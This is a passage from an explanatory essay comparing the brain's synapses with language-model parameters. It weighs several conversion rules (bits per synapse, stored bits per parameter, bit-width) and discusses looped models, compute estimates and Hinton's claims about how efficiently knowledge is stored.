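One possible benefit is protection against damage. Zheng and Meister see little sign of duplicated neurons in the brain, noting that a small stroke in the visual cortex can leave a person blind in part of the visual field. But a network can protect its memories without duplicating neurons. In Hopfield's network, every connection contributes a little to every pattern. Removing a random tenth of the connections weakens the signal for each pattern by 10%, but it also reduces the noise from other patterns by about 5%, so the signal-to-noise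 ratio falls by only about 5%. Although the stroke example is good evidence against spare copies of the visual machinery, it is therefore weak evidence about how the brain protects memories.

Spare capacity might also make learning faster. The people in the picture experiment learned from a single three-second look at each picture, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's networks needed 1,000 exposures to store two bits per parameter. Artificial networks do learn faster when they have spare capacity, but Song and Ye's fitted formula, extrapolated to a nearly empty network, still gives about 12 passes through the data. Spare capacity alone would therefore not explain learning from one look. Previous experience may explain some of it. Adults have spent years looking at objects, and large language models that have practised memorizing random sequences can learn a new one after a single exposure.

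A brain that learns at once and keeps on learning may also need more synapses to do so. In the simple model of two-valued synapses that overwrite old memories, a pool of a billion synapses would allow recognition of about 12,000 recent patterns, at one bit each at most, or 1.2 × 10^−5 bits per synapse. This matches Landauer's figure only because the pool was set at a billion, but the model does make it plausible that the brain uses so many synapses per bit. Such low storage is avoidable, since the same synapses would store far more in total if they were divided into many small, independent groups, as would synapses with the chain of internal variables that Benna and Fusi described.

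## Which figure should convert synapses into parameters

Converting synapses into parameters means multiplying the number of synapses by the bits per synapse, then dividing by the bits per parameter. The answer depends heavily on the figures used. Many comparisons use a round number of 10^14 synapses for the brain. At the 4.7 bits per synapse that Bartol and colleagues reported for rat CA1, these come to 4.7 × 10^14 bits. The table shows the equivalent number of parameters under each conversion rule.

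| Rule | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by a 16-bit format | 4.7 × 10^14 / 16 | 2.9 × 10^13 |
| Count each synapse as one parameter | 10^14 | 10^14 |
| Divide by 3.6 stored bits | 4.7 × 10^14 / 3.6 | 1.3 × 10^14 |
| Divide by 2 stored bits | 4.7 × 10^14 / 2 | 2.4 × 10^14 |
| Divide Landauer's lifetime memory by 2 stored bits | 10^9 / 2 | 5 × 10^8 |

The four answers based on synapses differ by a factor of eight, which is less than the tenfold range in estimates of the synapse count. The answer based on Landauer's memory tests is 200,000 times smaller than the one-for-one count. Choosing between 16 bits and two bits therefore matters far less than choosing between measurements of synapses and tests of memory.

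### Converting a network into itself

We can check a conversion rule by applying it to a language model, where it should return the model's actual number of parameters. Dividing 4.7 bits per synapse by two bits per parameter fails this check because the figures measure different things. The 4.7 bits measure how many strengths an observer could tell apart in a single synapse, while the two bits are the information per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li recovered from a whole trained network.

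Suppose a language model has a billion parameters. It retains its facts when each parameter has only eight bits, so an observer who examined one parameter at a time might conclude that each stores eight bits. Dividing the resulting total of eight billion bits by the two bits each parameter actually stores gives an estimate of four billion parameters, which is four times too high. Dividing by the 16 bits of the number format instead gives half a billion, which is half the true count. Dividing by stored bits produces a larger error for Hopfield's network, whose connection strengths have an entropy of 4.6 bits but store at most 0.28 bits each. The estimate is then 16 times the true number of connections.

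Some recent papers mix up these measures. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) multiplies 86 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses and 4.7 bits to get 2.8 × 10^15 bits. It describes this total as in line with Landauer's estimate, which it gives as 10^13 to 10^14 bits. Landauer actually estimated about 10^9 bits, so the paper's total is nearly three million times larger than his.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which measures the world's computing power in brains, mistakenly gives each synapse 4.7 distinguishable states. Bartol and colleagues found 26 states, which correspond to 4.7 bits. A synapse with 4.7 states could hold only 2.2 bits. The error matters little there because the paper rounds the brain's memory to the nearest power of ten and draws its conclusions from processing speed.

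### Pairs that measure the same thing

A consistent conversion has the same quantity on both sides. There are at least three candidates.

| Quantity | Brain | Artificial network | Parameters for 10^14 synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable strengths | 4.7 bits per synapse in CA1 | 4 to 8 bits per trained weight | 6 × 10^13 to 1.2 × 10^14 |
| Theoretical capacity | 1 bit per weight with fixed signs | 2 bits per weight with free signs | 5 × 10^13 |
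| Tested knowledge | 10^9 bits in total | 2 bits per parameter | 5 × 10^8 |

The number of distinguishable strengths a synapse has corresponds to the fewest levels a trained weight can have before the network loses what it learned. Networks lose nothing at eight bits, and those trained at four bits keep about 70% of their capacity. *From generative AI to the brain* (2025) compares the 16 possible values of a 4-bit weight with the limited number of strengths that a synapse seems to have, and notes that researchers still debate that number.

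Jake Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency*, which asks how close the brain comes to physical limits, also compares the roughly five bits of precision measured in hippocampal synapses with the five to eight bits per parameter that artificial networks need while they learn. Cannell counts GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters, as 10^12 bits, and a brain with 2 × 10^14 synapses as 10^15 bits. This makes the brain about 1,000 times larger than GPT-3, close to the ratio of about 1,140 from a plain count of connections, because the precision per synapse and per parameter is similar.

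The data are much better for weights than for synapses. Researchers can round a network's weights and recount the facts it stores, but the CA1 figure comes from 17 pairs of synapses, and synapses in the dentate gyrus gave only 2.7 bits. The two figures also measure slightly different things. The weight figure reflects how much error the network tolerates, while the synapse figure reflects how precisely biology sets synaptic strengths, which may be more precisely than the circuit requires.

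The same theorem gives a theoretical capacity for both parameters and synapses. A perceptron whose weights can be positive or negative stores up to two bits per weight, and fixing each weight's sign, as in most real synapses, cuts this to one bit. A synapse would then be worth half a parameter. These limits are exact for a single model neuron, but nobody has derived the corresponding limits for a cortical circuit or for a transformer after ordinary training.

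Of the three, only tested knowledge has been measured behaviourally in both networks and people. But the networks had stored as much as they could, while the people had not. Half a billion parameters is therefore the size of a network that could hold what a person has been shown to remember, and is weak evidence of how much a brain could hold.

### Bit-width and the cost of hardware

The best argument for using bit-width is that it determines how much memory a computer needs to store the network. A network with 10^14 weights takes up 200 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and 50 terabytes at 4 bits.

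Using fewer bits also saves energy. Cannell calculates the energy needed to run a brain-sized network on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. The weights are in memory about three centimetres from the circuits that use them. Moving 10^15 bits that far takes almost 3,000 joules, so using every weight 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. Halving the number of bits would halve the power. A brain doesn't have to move its weights because each synapse stores its strength where it is used, so only the neurons' signals have to travel.

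These are good reasons to use bit-width when planning a computer. But if engineers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit weights, the bit-width rule doubles the brain's size in parameters, from 2.9 × 10^13 to 5.9 × 10^13, although nothing about the brain has changed and the information stored in the network may not have changed either. The rule gives the number of 16-bit parameters needed to hold the brain's bits if each parameter stored a full 16 bits of information, but trained parameters store less than that.

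### Stored information and unused digits

Stored information avoids this problem because it excludes digits that hold nothing learned. It can also be used to estimate how many parameters a network needs when the amount to be stored is known. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024) that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Such an estimate does not require knowing how many bits the computer uses for each parameter.

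For the brain, using this method consistently means replacing 4.7 bits with an estimate of what synapses store. The closeness of paired synapses suggests up to 2.5 bits in CA1 and as little as 0.2 in the cortex. Dividing by 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter gives

$$\frac{0.2 \times 10^{14}}{3.6} \approx 6 \times 10^{12} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{2.5 \times 10^{14}}{2} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{14}$$

parameters. On these figures a synapse is worth somewhere between a twentieth of a parameter and slightly more than one.

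The main objection is that the brain's figure in this calculation is an estimate for one synapse multiplied by the number of synapses, rather than a measurement of stored information. This overstates the total if synapses repeat one another's information, as the connections in Hopfield's network do. The figure for parameters also depends on training. Language models store about two bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but about one bit after 100, which would double the number of parameters per synapse. Stored information is the right quantity for comparing how much two networks have learned, but the brain's total is unknown.

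### One synapse, one parameter

There is a reasonable argument for counting each synapse as one parameter. Most language models in capacity experiments stored between two and four bits per parameter. In theory, replacing a perceptron's two-valued weights with perfectly precise ones only raises its capacity from 0.83 to 2 bits per weight. If capacity per connection varies this little, correcting for it changes the estimated parameter count less than choosing between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses does.

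*Hostages* (2026) directly compares the 10^11 to 10^12 parameters of the largest current networks with the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and calls the comparison crude. Steve Newman, in *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, counts each synapse as at least one parameter because its strength can vary. Newman thinks fully describing a synapse might take several numbers, such as its recovery time and its sensitivity to different neurotransmitters.

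One reader of Newman's essay objected that the brain's effective number of parameters could be well below 10^14, because many synapses might be almost untrained and a brain that can only use local information might not tune them efficiently. Newman replied that a language model's parameters also start at random values, and asked why the brain should train its connections less well. The brain also forms and removes connections, so it can adjust more than their strengths.

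Theory supports the reader's point about learning rules. Hopfield's network can store 14 times as much with the best possible weights as with its local learning rule. The number of connections is the same in both cases, so counting them doesn't reveal the difference.

Counting also goes wrong when a network uses one parameter in many places. Many image-recognition networks apply a small filter at every position in a picture. A nine-parameter filter applied to 224 × 224 pixels is equivalent to about 450,000 separate connections. A brain cannot easily copy a strength from one synapse to another. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described the early visual cortex as having separate edge detectors for thousands of positions and dozens of orientations. For circuits like these, one parameter could replace thousands of synapses.

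The number of synapses in the brain has been a poor guide to how many parameters a network needs to perform as well as a person on some tasks. Cannell, extrapolating from the GPT models, expected rough human parity on benchmarks at slightly more than 10^14 parameters. The largest networks are still about 100 times smaller than that, yet Hinton points out that some of them win gold medals in mathematics and that AI already diagnoses patients better than doctors do. The number of synapses could still be a reasonable guide to storage capacity, which those tasks do not measure.

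### Why storage cannot convert operations

All the rules so far convert one kind of storage into another, so none of them can be used to estimate how much calculation a brain does. Suppose a network has a billion parameters and stores two billion bits. Using each weight once takes about two billion operations, a multiplication and an addition per weight. Using each weight a thousand times takes about two trillion operations, but the network still stores two billion bits.

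A *looped* language model uses its weights repeatedly in this way, passing its internal values through the same layers several times before it predicts the next token. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) found that looping leaves capacity at about two bits per parameter but makes models better at reasoning. A looped model with 1.4 billion parameters, which used its layers four times, scored 82% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Qwen3 4B, an ordinary model with almost three times as many parameters, scored 60%. On MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, the looped model scored 67% and Qwen3 4B scored 73%. The models had different training data, so looping may not fully explain the differences in their scores.

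Other experiments isolate the effect better. In *CHASE* (2026), a network that applied each of its four layers six times solved 99% of a set of nested arithmetic problems. A network with 24 separate layers, each used once, solved 37%, so extra calculation does not explain the gain. Looped networks, which reuse their layers, also did better than ordinary networks with the same number of parameters. Among looped networks that did the same number of layer computations, those with fewer layers and more repeats did better.

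Reusing the same weights can also change how much of a model's stored knowledge appears in its answers. The 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 41% on MMLU after one pass through its layers and 67% after four, with the same weights. Part of the gain arises because the model was trained to answer after four passes. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) tests at which pass a stored fact becomes readable from the network's internal values.

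Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured how much a repeat helps with ordinary text. They trained 116 models with the same number of layer computations per token but between one and eight uses of a shared block of layers. Their fitted formula for the effective number of parameters is

$$N_{\text{effective}} = N_{\text{once}} + r^{0.46}\,N_{\text{repeated}}$$

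Here r is the number of times the network uses the shared block. With r = 4, each shared parameter improves predictions as much as 1.9 ordinary ones would, but requires four times as much calculation as an ordinary one. A looped model with 410 million parameters is then equivalent to an ordinary model with 410 million for memory, 580 million for predicting text, and a billion for the calculation needed to train it.

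The precision needed during a calculation also differs from the information stored in a weight. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 weights, each a whole number from 0 to 15. Each weight takes four bits, but the total can reach 15,000, which takes 14 bits.

#### Carlsmith's count of operations

Carlsmith keeps these quantities apart, using the number of distinguishable synaptic strengths only as a guide to how precise each operation has to be. He estimates operations per second, and concludes that 10^15 are more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software and enough memory.

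Carlsmith also doubts that the brain is equivalent to a single number of operations. A town with a steel bridge can ask how many bricks it would need to build another that carries the same traffic, but asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge makes no sense until someone specifies what has to be the same. Converting synapses into parameters also requires specifying what has to match, which could be memory, knowledge or performance.

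Some of the older estimates that Carlsmith collected converted bits into operations. Robert Freitas (1996) estimated that synapses handle 10^14 bits per second and divided by 64, the number of bits in a supercomputer's word, to get about a trillion operations per second. Nick Bostrom (1998) multiplied the number of signals by five bits each and counted every bit as an operation, which gave about 10^17 operations per second. They also assumed different numbers of synapses and firing rates, but even for the same number of signals, Bostrom's method would give 320 times as many operations as Freitas's at one bit per signal.

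Memory and operations can also run out separately. Cannell estimates that one GPU from 2021 could do a brain-sized network's calculations at the brain's slow speed, but has less than a thousandth of the memory the network needs. Holding the network would take about 1,000 GPUs, which could then run 1,000 copies of it at once. In a later discussion, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Cannell also said that memory limits how large a model can be, while operations and the speed of moving data limit how fast it runs.

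Comparisons of power also have to account for speed. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) objects to comparing a GPU's hundreds of watts with the brain's tens of watts without considering how much each processes in a given time.

### Do models pack more knowledge into each connection?

Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has compared connection counts to argue that these networks learn better than brains. He told CBS News, in *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023), that the biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections and the brain about 100 trillion, yet a chatbot knows far more than a person. This suggested to him that the chatbot has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". Earlier that year, Fortune (2023) reported a similar argument, in which GPT-4 knows hundreds of times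 more than any one person.

This argument compares tested knowledge in models and in people, and the observation behind it is plausible. At two bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store 2 × 10^12 bits, or 2,000 times Landauer's estimate for a person. The model has a hundredth as many connections as a brain, so it would store 200,000 times as much per connection.

But a better learning method is only one possible explanation, because the model also had far more to learn from. *Hostages* estimates that a person encounters 10^8 to 10^9 words by adulthood. Qwen3's training text contained 36 trillion tokens, well over 10,000 times as much. At Landauer's rate of two bits per second, a person would need about 48,000 years of waking hours to take in 2 × 10^12 bits, so a brain wouldn't have time to acquire that much knowledge, however good its learning method is.

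The number of exposures also matters. The two-bit figure requires 1,000 exposures to each fact, while people can remember a picture after one look. Models seem to store more in each connection but learn less from each exposure than people do. In a talk summarized in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Surya Ganguli* (2026), Ganguli, a Stanford researcher, said that AI needs orders of magnitude more exposure to language than people do.

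Hinton himself has given an explanation based on the amount of data. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) wrote that thousands of identical copies of a network can study different data and share what they learn by averaging their weight changes. He gave this as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person, though in his abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* he called it one of the reasons. People can't combine their synapses this way, which limits how brains share knowledge but doesn't show that any one brain stores it inefficiently.

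In the 2026 interview, Hinton described brains and models as solving slightly different problems. A person has 100 trillion connections and lives for two or three billion seconds, which gives tens of thousands of connections for each second of life. A language model has few connections and an enormous amount of experience. Qwen3 8B, for example, trained on about 4,500 tokens per parameter. Hinton still thinks that backpropagation, the method that calculates how to adjust each weight in an artificial network, is very good at packing knowledge into few connections. A brain, he argued, needs to learn as much as possible from each experience, which is one reason to suspect that it learns in some other way.

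Cannell concludes instead that language models may use parameters about as efficiently as the brain but use data far less efficiently. The disagreement is largely about what the brain's synapses store. Cannell estimates that a person takes in about 10^15 bits over a lifetime, from ten billion glances of a million pixels each, compressed to a tenth of a bit per pixel. This is about the same as Cannell's figure for the brain's storage, which he says is probably no coincidence. It is also a million times more than Landauer's estimate of what people remember.

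The brain may store as much information per synapse as a language model stores per parameter if synapses retain much of that sensory experience in a form that memory tests miss. If people retain little beyond what the tests reveal, models store far more per parameter, but the shortage of input could explain the difference without any fault in the brain's learning method.
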